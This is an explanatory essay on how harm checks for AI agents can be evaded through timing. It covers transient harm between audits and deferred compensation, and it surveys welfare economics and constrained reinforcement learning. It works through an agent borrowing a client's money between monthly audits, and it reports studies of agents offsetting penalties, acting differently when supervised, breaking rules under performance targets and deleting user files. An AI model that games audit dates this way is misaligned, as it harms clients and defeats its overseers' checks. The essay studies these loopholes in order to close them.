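# Timing loopholes in harm checks on AI agents: transient harm and deferred compensation

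## No-worse-off checks and their two timing loopholes

A no-worse-off rule forbids an AI agent (a system that acts on its own, for instance by moving money or filing forms) from leaving anyone with less welfare than they would have had without the agent. To enforce the rule, someone has to check people's welfare against a reference level at particular times, and the agent can time its actions around these checks. It can cause transient harm, a loss that begins after one check and ends before the next. It can also offer deferred compensation, a promise to make up for a present loss later, which it may never keep.

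### Why such a rule, and what it needs

The idea dates back at least to 1859, when John Stuart Mill argued that the only ground for restraining a person against their will is "to prevent harm to others". *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) turns Mill's principle into a constraint on the players of a game. Each player pursues their own payoff, but may not settle on an outcome that cuts someone else's payoff below a reference point. A no-worse-off rule similarly lets an AI agent do its task as well as it can, as long as this makes nobody worse off.

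One reason to want this is that a high total can hide individual losses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models, and calculated how each person would fare under models built in different ways. Under the model that maximised total welfare, some people fared worse than they would have under a model that picked its answers at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person capped those losses but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more.

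Another reason is that designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that a designer can usually describe the task fairly well, but describing how the agent should treat the rest of the world would require covering everything that might go wrong. A general limit on damage is a rough substitute for that description.

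Such a limit needs a measure of welfare, a baseline, and a time at which to compare a person's welfare with that baseline. The measure can be money or something broader. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail use utility numbers so that psychological losses count as well as financial ones. The baseline is how well off a person would have been without the agent's interference, or another stated reference level. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the world in which nobody deploys the agent. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a model that chooses at random. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail allow any outcome of the game as the baseline and don't argue for a particular one. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, partly because different baselines give an agent different incentives.

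The time of comparison gets less attention than the other two. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to build agents that change the world as little as possible, divide the problem into a baseline, a measure of impact and a model for predicting effects. Lindner and colleagues divide it into a baseline, a measure of deviation and a weight for the penalty. The date of the comparison is not an item of its own on either list, though both works run into it. Other definitions dissolve it. Marklund and colleagues add up rewards over the whole future,

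r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

where r(s) is the value of the world being in state s and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that multiplies a cost or benefit for each step of delay. The baseline value is the expected size of this sum with no agent. An agent counts as detrimental if its own expected sum is lower, so a bad month followed by a good enough year comes out as beneficial. The welfare measure of Wojtowicz and colleagues is an average over all the questions that a model will face, and it has no dates in it at all.

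The game-theoretic version shows most clearly how a rule about outcomes can permit harm along the way. Suppose two players start from an outcome that gives each of them 2. The row player may move to an outcome that gives row 1 and column 4. The column player may not stay there, since that would leave row below the reference point of 2, but may move on to an outcome that gives both players 3. The no-harm constraint allows row's payoff to go from 2 to 1 to 3 because it applies only to decisions to stay. The temporary drop harms nobody in the game, because players receive payoffs only for the outcome at which play stops, but people affected by an agent do experience such drops.

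Some notation keeps these matters apart. Let w(t) be a person's welfare at time t and b(t) their baseline at t. The welfare margin is

h(t) = w(t) − b(t),

and a negative margin means that the person is worse off at that time. Each person has a margin of their own, so a gain for one cannot cover a loss for another. A check is a moment at which someone measures whether the margin is negative. With checks at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, an agent passes if h(tₖ) ≥ 0 at every one of them. An end-state check compares only the final state with the baseline. None of these conditions mentions the times in between.

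### Ana's $1,000

An agent manages money for several clients, and an auditor checks the accounts on the first of each month. One client, Ana, has $1,000 in her account. Without the agent's interference, the money would stay there and earn nothing, so her baseline is $1,000 throughout. Her welfare in this example is the money she can spend.

In case A, the agent takes the $1,000 on the 3rd, earns $40 with it, returns the $1,000 on the 28th and keeps the $40. Ana's margin is zero until the 3rd, −$1,000 for the next 25 days, and zero again from the 28th. The auditor measures it on the 1st of that month and the 1st of the next, finds zero both times, and passes the agent. Ana's interim loss is what she went without in between, here the use of $1,000 for 25 days. If her rent was due on the 15th, that loss may have been serious.

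A better baseline would make the agent return more money, but it would not add a measurement between the 3rd and the 28th. If the agent owed Ana the return on her money, her baseline on the next 1st would be $1,040 and the auditor would find her $40 short. But an agent that earned $60 could return $1,040, keep $20 and pass again, and Ana's balance would still be at the bottom of the graph for the same 25 days.

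In case B the agent takes the $1,000 on the 3rd and leaves a written promise to repay $1,000 in two years. Ana's margin drops to −$1,000 as before, and this time it stays there for two years, or for good if nobody pays. On the next 1st the auditor finds no cash in the account, finds the promise, and records it as an asset at its face value:

$0 in cash + $1,000 promised − $1,000 baseline = $0.

So case B needs two lines on the graph, one for Ana's actual margin, at −$1,000, and one for the margin the auditor records, at zero. The agent passes the check because the check uses the recorded margin. The promise is presumably worth something to Ana, though less than its face value if she would rather have the money now or doubts that she will get it.

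The two loopholes need separate repairs, because the agent in case A exploits the date of the check and the agent in case B exploits what the auditor counts as an asset. Daily audits would expose case A on the first day after the taking, but not case B, in which the books balance every day for two years. An auditor who refused to count promises would expose case B at the next monthly check but would still miss case A, where the books contain no promise.

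Cases A and B differ from harm that first appears after the last check, such as a tax bill that reaches Ana a year after the audits have stopped, because the loss exists while the auditor is still making checks. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) isolate that late kind of effect in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*. They replayed fixed tool calls in which an agent requests a change to a stored value and the change takes effect between 0 and 250 milliseconds later. Scoring when the run stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, and waiting for the change to finish gave 200 out of 200. They propose withholding a final verdict until nothing still pending could alter it. That would help with case B, where the unpaid promise is still pending, but not with case A, where everything has finished by the 1st.

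Agent tests commonly check the final state. *τ²*, a benchmark for customer service agents, scores the final state of a database and the agent's final message. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines runs with perfect scores on *τ²* and reports, among other breaches of procedure, 11 instances in which an agent skipped a required calculator and did the calculation in plain text. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, has an outcome checker that passes a bank-dispute task if the agent filed the right dispute, even if it didn't first give the customer the required disclosures. A separate grader judges the process. These breaches are procedural and may have harmed no one, but they show that an agent's conduct during a task can vary while the final state stays the same.

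The amount of computation required is part of the explanation. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presents a set of simulated worlds for testing side effects, where the tester finds the baseline by running a copy of the world forward with an inactive agent. Because chance affects those worlds, the tester has to do this many times and compare the spread of results with and without the agent's actions. *SafeLife 1.0* describes the procedure as computationally demanding and suggests that it makes most sense at the end of an episode.

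### Why the agent need not intend to deceive

Case A looks like embezzlement, and a human manager who did it would probably know that they were hiding something. An agent can arrive at the same plan just by comparing profits. Suppose it lists its possible plans, discards those that would fail the test on the 1st, and picks the most profitable of the rest. Leaving Ana's money alone earns $0 and passes. Taking the money and keeping it earns $1,000 and fails. Borrowing it from the 3rd to the 28th earns $40 and passes, so the agent borrows it. If the auditor accepts promises at face value, the plan in case B passes too, and the agent holds $1,000 for two years. This calculation doesn't consider what the auditor believes. Ana's 25 days without her money don't affect the choice, because the test applies only on the 1st.

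Very simple learning agents do something similar. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and pays a penalty for any difference between the world and what it would have been had the agent done nothing. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Pairing an action that increases a measured harm with one that reduces it by at least as much is called offsetting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) reports experiments in which penalties with this do-nothing baseline produced offsetting when they penalized the agent for rescuing the vase. The vase example is case A in reverse, since the agent undoes something good after collecting the reward, but in both cases a later action cancels an earlier one's effect on the measured harm.

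Frequent measurement does not necessarily prevent this. Naiff and Goel discuss a penalty that, at every step, charges the agent for the change in distance from the baseline since the previous step. Ignoring discounting, Ana's case produces a $1,000 charge on the 3rd, when the distance grows, and a $1,000 refund on the 28th, when it shrinks, for a total of zero. In general, the intermediate charges cancel and the total depends only on the final distance, so even a daily penalty of this kind amounts to an end-state check.

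In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test world for a related problem. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, which the agent can observe, and the agent is punished for stepping on a certain tile only when the supervisor is there. The designers want the agent to behave the same way in both conditions, but the reward it learns from doesn't include this goal. Leike and colleagues did not expect the two standard learning agents they tested to do well on such problems, because neither had a mechanism for handling them. They compare the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The agent in Ana's case doesn't need to detect an audit, because knowing the audit dates is enough.

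There is also evidence that ordinary commercial pressure is enough to make agents built on current language models break rules. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models in economic roles, including portfolio management. When the models had only a performance target and nobody asked them to break a rule, they broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions, depending on the model. All eight refused when a user asked them outright to exceed a limit on the size of a portfolio position. With just a return target, two of them exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases, and two more in over 30%. A position limit is much simpler than a no-worse-off rule, and the tests did not involve borrowing between audits, so they do not measure how often an agent would find case A. They do suggest that an agent that refuses to take Ana's money on request might still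 take it to meet a target.

### Three views and four questions

People who want a no-worse-off rule can disagree about what it should require. Some think only the net result matters, so Ana has no complaint in case A. Others want a trajectory constraint, which requires that the margin never be negative at any point on the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, including everything between checks. The agent breaks this constraint on the 3rd in both cases. A third group would allow a temporary loss if the agent has secured repayment before it causes the harm, for example with collateral, an asset that it pledges in advance and forfeits if it fails to pay. The disagreement depends on four questions: whether a harm that someone later undoes or repays still counts, whether checks at intervals can catch harm done between them, what a promise of later repayment is worth, and what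 a constraint at every moment would rule out.

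## The view that only the net result matters

On this view, an agent keeps the no-worse-off rule if each person's welfare margin h is zero or higher on some final date T (h(T) ≥ 0), whatever it was before. The main argument is that people care about how they end up, and restricting what happens along the way can leave them worse off. Suppose an agent can either leave Ana's account at $1,000 or make a payment that lowers it to $900 for one day and then raises it to $1,200 permanently. A ban on temporary losses would spare Ana the day at $900 but leave her $200 poorer in the end. People agree to surgery and invest their savings for similar reasons.

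### Compensation paid and compensation possible

Economists have long compared situations in this before-and-after way. Their least controversial standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Hicks (1939) explained that an economist has to weight gains and losses to add them up across people, and he saw no good reason to prefer one set of weights to another. A change without losers avoids this problem because the economist only has to compare each person's position with their own earlier one.

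Few real policies have no losers, though. When Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on grain, in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that an economist could still recommend the repeal by showing that the gainers could compensate the landowners in full and remain better off. He thought that whether they should actually do so was a political question. Hicks proposed the same test that year. According to the entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Hicks wanted reformers to be more explicit about what payments would be appropriate, but he did not recommend that losers always be paid.

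The difference is easy to write down. Let gᵢ be the money that person i gains from a change before any compensation (negative for a loser), and let tᵢ be the compensation that i receives (negative if i pays), with all the tᵢ adding up to zero. The change is a Pareto improvement if the gainers make the payments and, as a result,

gᵢ + tᵢ ≥ 0 for everyone, and gᵢ + tᵢ > 0 for at least one person.

The Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that some set of payments would have this effect. If money is the only good, such payments exist exactly when the gᵢ add up to more than zero. So the test does add gains and losses across people, measured in dollars.

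Now take Ana's case B, in which the agent takes her $1,000 and promises to repay it in two years. Suppose it earns $100 with the money in that time. Ignoring what the wait costs Ana, the final positions are these:

| | Ana | Agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the promise | $0 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Agent breaks the promise | −$1,000 | +$1,100 | +$100 |

If the agent pays, the result is a Pareto improvement. If it doesn't, Ana is down $1,000, but the result still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the agent has $1,100 and could pay her. The sum is $100 in both rows, so the test gives the same result whether the promise is kept or broken. An auditor who takes the promise at face value also fails to separate the two cases. They believe they are checking for a Pareto improvement, but they have shown at most that compensation is possible.

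Hypothetical compensation also has a logical problem. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor–Hicks test. Suppose that under policy x, Adam has two loaves of bread and Eve has one bottle of wine, while under policy y, Adam has one loaf and Eve has two bottles. Each would rather have one loaf and one bottle than two of either. In a move from x to y, Eve gains a bottle. She could give it to Adam, leaving him better off than under x and herself no worse off. In a move from y to x, Adam gains a loaf and could likewise make Eve better off by giving it to her, at no loss to himself. Scitovsky called it an "absurd result" that both moves pass the test.

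Actual payment removes the contradiction. If nobody is worse off under y than under x and somebody is better off, then going back to x makes that person worse off, so the return cannot be a Pareto improvement. Pareto himself seems to have wanted real payments. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) found him arguing in an 1894 article that compensation should count only if someone actually pays it, although some economists have credited him with an early version of the hypothetical test. Someone who judges agents by net results has good reason to follow Pareto here, because a no-worse-off rule exists to protect individuals, and the Kaldor–Hicks test allows a loss of any size to one person as long as others gain more.

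### A welfare floor with no dates

The harm-bounded alignment that Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed in August 2026 is a current, fully formal rule of this type. In their model, an AI system repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two answers to a question. A list of numbers ψ, the system's impact, summarises its choices over all the questions it will face, with common questions counting for more. Another list, θₙ, describes the preferences of person n. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that person's welfare, θₙ·ψ. A system that chooses at random gives everyone a welfare of zero. The designer then picks the impact that

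maximises the sum of wₙ(θₙ·ψ) over all n, subject to θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every n,

where wₙ is the weight that the designer gives to person n and bₙ is that person's welfare floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest four ways to set the floors:

- At zero, nobody may do worse than under a system that chooses at random.
- At the welfare a person would get from a random dictatorship, in which the system draws one person by lottery and chooses as that person would. Nobody then has reason to prefer the lottery.
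- At minus a fraction ε of the most welfare that any system could give the person. With ε = 0.1, someone whose ideal system would give them 50 may end up at −5, so this choice permits small losses.
- At the highest level that the designer can guarantee to everybody at once. The designer then picks the best total among the systems that meet it.

A designer can always meet a floor of zero, since a system that chooses at random does so. Higher floors may be impossible to meet for everyone at once. When a solution exists, it is the system that maximises total welfare with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. Each further rise in the floors reduces total welfare by at least as much as the previous rise of the same size. In the data on language model answers, most of this loss came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet.

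Because θₙ·ψ is an average, the order of the questions does not affect it. Suppose Ana asks two kinds of question equally often, and the system gives her a welfare of −2 on one kind and +4 on the other. Her average is +1, which is above a floor of zero. If all the −2 questions come in January and all the +4 questions in February, her average is still +1, although she spent January below the baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues built the floors to handle disagreement between people and take no position on temporary losses. They show that a precise no-worse-off rule can work without dates, but not that it should. They also leave open who should choose the floors, and choosing T would raise the same question.

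### What players gain when the rule ignores the steps

One argument from game theory is that ignoring intermediate steps can be good for everyone. The game described earlier, in which two players go from 2 each, through 1 and 4, to 3 each, is the prisoners' dilemma. In the usual analysis, self-interested players end up with 2 each, even though both would prefer 3 each. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail show that their no-harm constraint lets the players reach 3 each. They define a no-harm equilibrium as a plan of play in which each player looks ahead to how the game will end and always picks the best option for themselves that the constraint allows. Such an equilibrium exists from every starting reference point, and its outcome is always Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Conversely, every Pareto optimal outcome is the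 equilibrium outcome from some reference point.

The row player can accept a drop from 2 to 1 on the first step because the constraint stops the column player from settling there. A rule that kept both payoffs at 2 or above after every step would prevent this. Whichever player moves first from the starting point drops to 1, so neither could move, and both would stay at 2 permanently.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the net-result view, but it only partly applies to AI agents. The row player chooses their own temporary loss and knows how it will end, while Ana does neither. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail exempt intermediate states partly because these may be only steps in the players' reasoning, whereas Ana's account is actually empty.

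The result also depends on foresight. Whenever a player chooses to stay at an outcome, it becomes the new reference point. In one of their examples, short-sighted players can therefore move from 2 each to an outcome worth 1 to row and 0 to column. On the way, row stays at an outcome that gives row 0. This is allowed because it harms only row, but it lowers row's reference point from 2 to 0. Column may then stay at the outcome that gives row 1, since 1 is more than 0. A net-result rule for agents should use a baseline fixed in advance, so that a client's own mistake does not lower the standard the agent must meet.

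### Inspection and repair

Checking only the net result is more practical because it takes fewer measurements. An auditor with 1,000 clients who checks each of them once at the end of a 30-day month makes 1,000 measurements. Checking every hour would take 720,000, and each would need an estimate of how well off the client would have been at that hour without the agent. An auditor who checks only the end state also doesn't need to understand what the agent did to reach it.

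Software gives a good example of this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. To score a run, a program compared the files left at the end with the files that should have been there, including their contents and permissions. This comparison worked equally well whether the damage came from a short readable script or from a compiled program whose source code was unavailable. Files are easier to check this way than a person's welfare, because nobody has a comparable list of what that welfare should look like on a given date.

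The other practical argument is about incentives. Suppose an agent sends Ana's $1,000 to the wrong account by mistake. Getting it back would cost the agent $30, and failing the no-worse-off rule would cost it $500. If only the final state counts, the agent repairs the mistake because spending $30 avoids losing $500. If any loss, however brief, counts as a permanent failure, the agent owes the $500 either way and gains nothing by spending the $30.

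That comparison is a little unfair to stricter rules. A charge of $20 for every day that Ana is short would also give the agent a reason to repair the mistake, and to do it quickly. Under a pure end-state rule, the agent gains nothing by repairing it on the 4th rather than the 30th. The end-state rule also gives the agent little reason to avoid careless mistakes that are easy to fix. So the incentive argument works against a rule that gives no credit for repairing a loss, but not against every rule that counts temporary losses.

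The argument matters only if agents can notice damage and undo it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user approves them. After each command, the agent sees a list of changed files and can return to an earlier snapshot. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 11 tasks with hidden damage and gave it no extra instruction to look for destructive changes. It noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In one of these, it ran a program that was supposed to check code for errors, saw that two files had disappeared, judged this unusual for such a tool and returned to the earlier snapshot. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one task, where it took the program apart before running it and asked the user what to do.

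In one of the three failures, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal for the task. In the other two, it judged that overwritten settings looked like a proper result. An agent repairs only what it recognises as damage, whatever the rule rewards. The user could still reject the changes in these three cases because YoloFS had not yet applied them to the real files. For the same reason, the user had no interim loss in any of the 11 tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can reverse changes than that reversal makes up for a loss someone has already suffered.

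Outside the laboratory, reversal is often impossible. Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports made clear whether the losses were recoverable, 40% of cases were partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% took the user substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. People may be more likely to post about disasters than about small mishaps, so the true share of permanent losses could be lower. Some harms, such as the leak of a password, cannot be reversed even in principle. These cases are easy to judge on the net-result view, because an agent fails if it can't restore or compensate the person.

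Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied what a good repair looks like after an agent that operates a desktop computer has already caused harm. They assume that something has labelled each state of the computer as harmful or safe. A recovery is a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, s_T), that starts in a harmful state. The agent should act so as to

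maximise the expected value of R(τ), subject to s_T being a safe state,

where R(τ) scores how well the whole sequence matches what people want from a recovery. The constraint applies only to the last state, as in an end-state check. The score depends on the route as well.

To find out what belongs in the score, Li and colleagues had 20 people with programming skills compare recovery plans and explain their choices. From these explanations, they identified eight qualities: how thorough the plan is, how well it targets the core problem, how likely it is to work, how quickly someone can carry it out, whether it prevents a recurrence, whether it avoids new harms, how well it keeps people informed and how far it respects the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons of pairs of plans from a larger group. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if those plans were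 somewhat less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. Respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support scenarios, and speed mattered more in urban traffic scenarios. Two people who judged the same pair often disagreed, with agreement of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These preferences don't fit the simplest version of the net-result view well. If people cared only about the final state, they would care about the speed of a repair only where delay makes that state worse. Avoiding new harms fits the view better, at least when those harms last. A supporter can reply that delay does make things worse in most of these scenarios, for instance when private data is in a public channel, and the study doesn't separate this reason for wanting a fast repair from a preference for speed itself.

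Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a benchmark of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. In one task, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. In the example recovery, it deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the correct channel and tells the people concerned. Li and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two systems in which Sonnet wrote ten plans and another model chose one. When the choosing model was trained on the 1,130 human comparisons, people preferred the system's recoveries to those of Sonnet alone about 67% of the time. When it had only a written description of the eight qualities, the figure was 61%. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the gains were 120 and 75 points, respectively. These scores are relative, so they show that recoveries improved but not how often the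 agent put things right.

Neither experiment varied whether repair counted in the agent's favour, so they do not test the incentive argument directly. Neither group of researchers claims that repair excuses the harm. Li and colleagues warn that having recovery tools could weaken the incentive to invest in prevention, and they present recovery as a supplement to preventive safeguards. YoloFS likewise asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because a read cannot be undone.

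### The verdict on Ana's two cases

In case A, Ana has her $1,000 back before the next 1st, so the agent passes. Critics say that this lets an agent borrow anyone's money without asking. The best reply is that many of the losses they have in mind still exist on the 1st. If Ana had to borrow to pay her rent on the 15th and the lender charged her $50, she ends the month $50 below her baseline and the agent fails. To find such losses, the auditor has to look beyond the account itself, so the check takes more work than it first seemed to.

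The baseline can also include a price for the use of Ana's money. If she could have lent out $1,000 at 12% a year, 25 days would have earned her about $8.22. The agent then has to return $1,008.22, which leaves it $31.78 of its $40 profit. Someone may still object that Ana never agreed to the loan. A supporter of the net-result view can accept this and say that permission needs a separate rule, just as a burglar who leaves a house exactly as he found it has still trespassed. But the net-result view still does not count harm that leaves no trace, such as 25 days of worry, unless the auditor puts a price on that as well.

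Supporters can reject case B more firmly. On the version of the view that requires actual payment, the agent fails because Ana is $1,000 short on the next 1st. It could pass only if T were two years away and it had paid by then. Someone other than the agent therefore has to fix T in advance, or the agent could keep moving the date. Even if T is fixed at two years away, Ana goes without her money for that long before anyone can say that the agent broke the rule, and by then it may have nothing left to pay her with.

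## The view that the constraint must hold at every moment

On this view, an agent must keep every person's welfare margin at zero or above at all times, including when nobody is measuring it. The main argument is that a shortfall does its damage while it lasts. Ana has to pay her rent on the 15th, so $1,000 returned to her on the 28th comes too late. Under the net-result view, an auditor can count the harms that follow from such a shortfall, but only those the auditor finds and can put a value on. A constraint that holds at every moment forbids the shortfall itself, so nobody has to find and value its effects.

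The constraint also prevents the agent from timing its withdrawals around audits. If any shortfall counts, borrowing Ana's money between two audits violates the constraint just as keeping it does, so the agent's best remaining plan is to leave the account alone. The constraint also doesn't require anyone to trust the agent's forecasts. An agent that takes $1,000 and fully expects to return it on the 28th may lose the money first, and Ana bears that risk until then with nothing in return.

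An opponent will bring up the payment that lowers Ana's account to $900 for one day and then raises it permanently to $1,200. A supporter can answer that the agent should put up the $100 itself and take it back a day later, so that Ana still ends up $200 ahead and never has less than she started with. If the agent has no money and nobody will lend it $100 for a day against a return of $300, the forecast is probably less safe than it looks. This answer works less well for surgery, because nobody can bear the pain for the patient. Surgeons rely on consent instead, so a supporter would have to add an exception for consent to the rule.

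### Four rules applied to one trajectory

Suppose an agent works from day 0 to day 4, and an auditor checks on days 0, 2 and 4. A client's welfare margin on the five days is

h(0) = $0, h(1) = −$100, h(2) = $0, h(3) = $80, h(4) = $80.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, four possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Condition | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin | h(T) ≥ 0 | $80 | Pass |
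| Discounted sum | h(0) + γh(1) + γ²h(2) + … ≥ 0 | 0 − 90 + 0 + 58.32 + 52.49 = $20.81 | Pass |
| Margin at each check | h(tₖ) ≥ 0 for every check k | $0, $0, $80 | Pass |
| Minimum margin | min h(t) ≥ 0 over all t | −$100 | Fail |

An agent that meets the minimum-margin rule meets the other three as well. If the margin is never negative, it isn't negative at the end or at any check, and a sum of non-negative amounts can't be negative either. The table shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

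The other three results also depend on choices unrelated to how bad the loss was. If the $100 loss fell on day 2 instead of day 1, the agent would fail the rule about checks but still pass the rules about the final margin and the discounted sum. If γ were 0.8, the discounted sum for the original trajectory would be −$6.27, and the agent would fail that rule. The minimum stays at −$100 in both variations.

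### Limits on the total and limits at each step

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, have worked with both kinds of rule. Their basic model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost for each transition and a budget d for the whole trajectory. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the condition on a policy as

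E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d,

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and E means the average over everything that chance might bring. The state-wise version has no sum and no average. It requires Cₜ ≤ L at every transition, where L is a fixed limit.

Suppose the cost on a given day is Ana's shortfall, which is $100 when her margin is −$100 and zero when her margin is positive. The agent runs for ten days without discounting, under either a total budget of $50 or a limit of $5 a day. One policy borrows $40 from Ana for a single day, which is within the budget but eight times the daily limit. Another policy has a one in ten chance of taking $400 for a day. Its expected cost is also $40, so it meets the budget, although Ana is missing $400 in one run out of ten. Under the budget, the agent can average losses across days, as the first policy does, or across possible runs, as the second does.

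Keeping to the $5 limit every day also keeps the ten-day total within $50. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version. If the budget equals the discounted sum of the per-step limits, every policy that satisfies the state-wise rule is also feasible in the CMDP, but not the other way round.

A limit at every step can still permit a large loss if it applies to the average. The algorithm in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* bounds expected cost, and a policy with a 1% chance of taking $400 on a given day has an expected cost of only $4 for that day, which is under the $5 limit. A later algorithm, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), therefore aims to satisfy the constraint at every step with high probability. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*,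 explain the need with the example of a Mars rover. A single violation may destroy the rover, so safety on average is of little use.

Setting the budget to zero also closes the gap. Shortfalls are never negative, so their expected sum can be zero only if the chance of any shortfall is zero. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to turn a constraint on all future steps into a limit on a single number. They assign a cost of 1 to unsafe states and 0 to safe ones, and require the discounted sum to be zero or less. In their experiments, however, they allowed a sum of up to 0.1 to prevent overly cautious behaviour. That tolerance permits a 10% chance of one violation on the next step. The method fails if the cost can be negative, because gains then cancel losses, as in the discounted sum in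 the table.

Gains in one period can also hide losses in another when an agent learns over many episodes. Suppose that Ana's result is $100 above the required level in one month, $100 below it in the next, and so on. The usual measure, soft violation, is the total shortfall left after subtracting any surpluses, so here it stays at zero. Hard violation counts only the bad months, so it grows by $100 every two months. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses both measures and notes that guarantees on either one do not make each episode safe during learning. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm whose hard violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

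Both measures treat an episode as one number, so a loss on the 3rd and a gain on the 28th can still cancel out within the month. The name of a guarantee doesn't always make this clear. For example, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves "zero constraint violation", meaning that the expected cost of every episode stays within its limit.

### Staying inside the safe set

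In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other changing systems, a set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Supporters of a trajectory constraint want this property for the set of safe states, which for a single client are those with h ≥ 0. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines safety as forward invariance of a safe set.

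One way to get this property is to limit how fast the margin may shrink. Pick a number η between 0 and 1 and require at every step that

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − η)·h(t).

If h(t) is zero or more, the right-hand side is too, so h(t+1) can't be negative, and the same reasoning covers every later step. With η = 0.2, an agent may lower a margin of $100 to $80, then to $64, and so on, but never below zero. A function used this way is called a control barrier function. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes a method that replaces any action that would break the inequality with the nearest action that satisfies it. To tell which actions to replace, the agent needs a good model of their effects.

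A state can have a non-negative margin and still be unsafe. Suppose the agent signs a contract on the 10th that will take $300 from Ana's account on the 20th, and nobody can cancel it. Her margin is still zero on the 19th, but nothing the agent does can keep it from falling the next day. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) handles this problem for a very fast aircraft by dividing the possible states into a finite number of groups and removing any group from which no action is safe. Removing one group can leave others without a safe action, so it repeats the procedure until there are no more groups to remove.

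In Ana's case, pruning first removes the state in which she is $300 short. The state in which she has all her money but the contract is waiting leads only to that one, so pruning removes it next. The state with no contract stays, because the agent can decline to sign. A constraint that must hold at every moment therefore stops the agent from signing on the 10th, ten days before Ana would have lost anything.

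A bound on expected cost doesn't guarantee forward invariance, which requires that a system starting in the safe set never leave it. A positive budget permits an exit if the loss is small, short or unlikely enough. For example, the policy that draws lots meets its $50 budget but leaves the safe set in one run out of ten. In case A, Ana's account violates invariance by leaving the set on the 3rd, even though it returns on the 28th.

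### Judging a whole history

The most developed account of when to assess an agent that affects several people is about fairness between them. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, starts with two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B. The cheaper plan sends A 20,000 doses a month for two months, then sends B 20,000 a month for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the cheaper one people in B wait two months for their first dose, and some may fall ill in that time.

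| Doses received so far (A / B) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country at a time | 20,000 / 0 | 40,000 / 0 | 40,000 / 20,000 | 40,000 / 40,000 |
| Both countries together | 10,000 / 10,000 | 20,000 / 20,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 40,000 / 40,000 |

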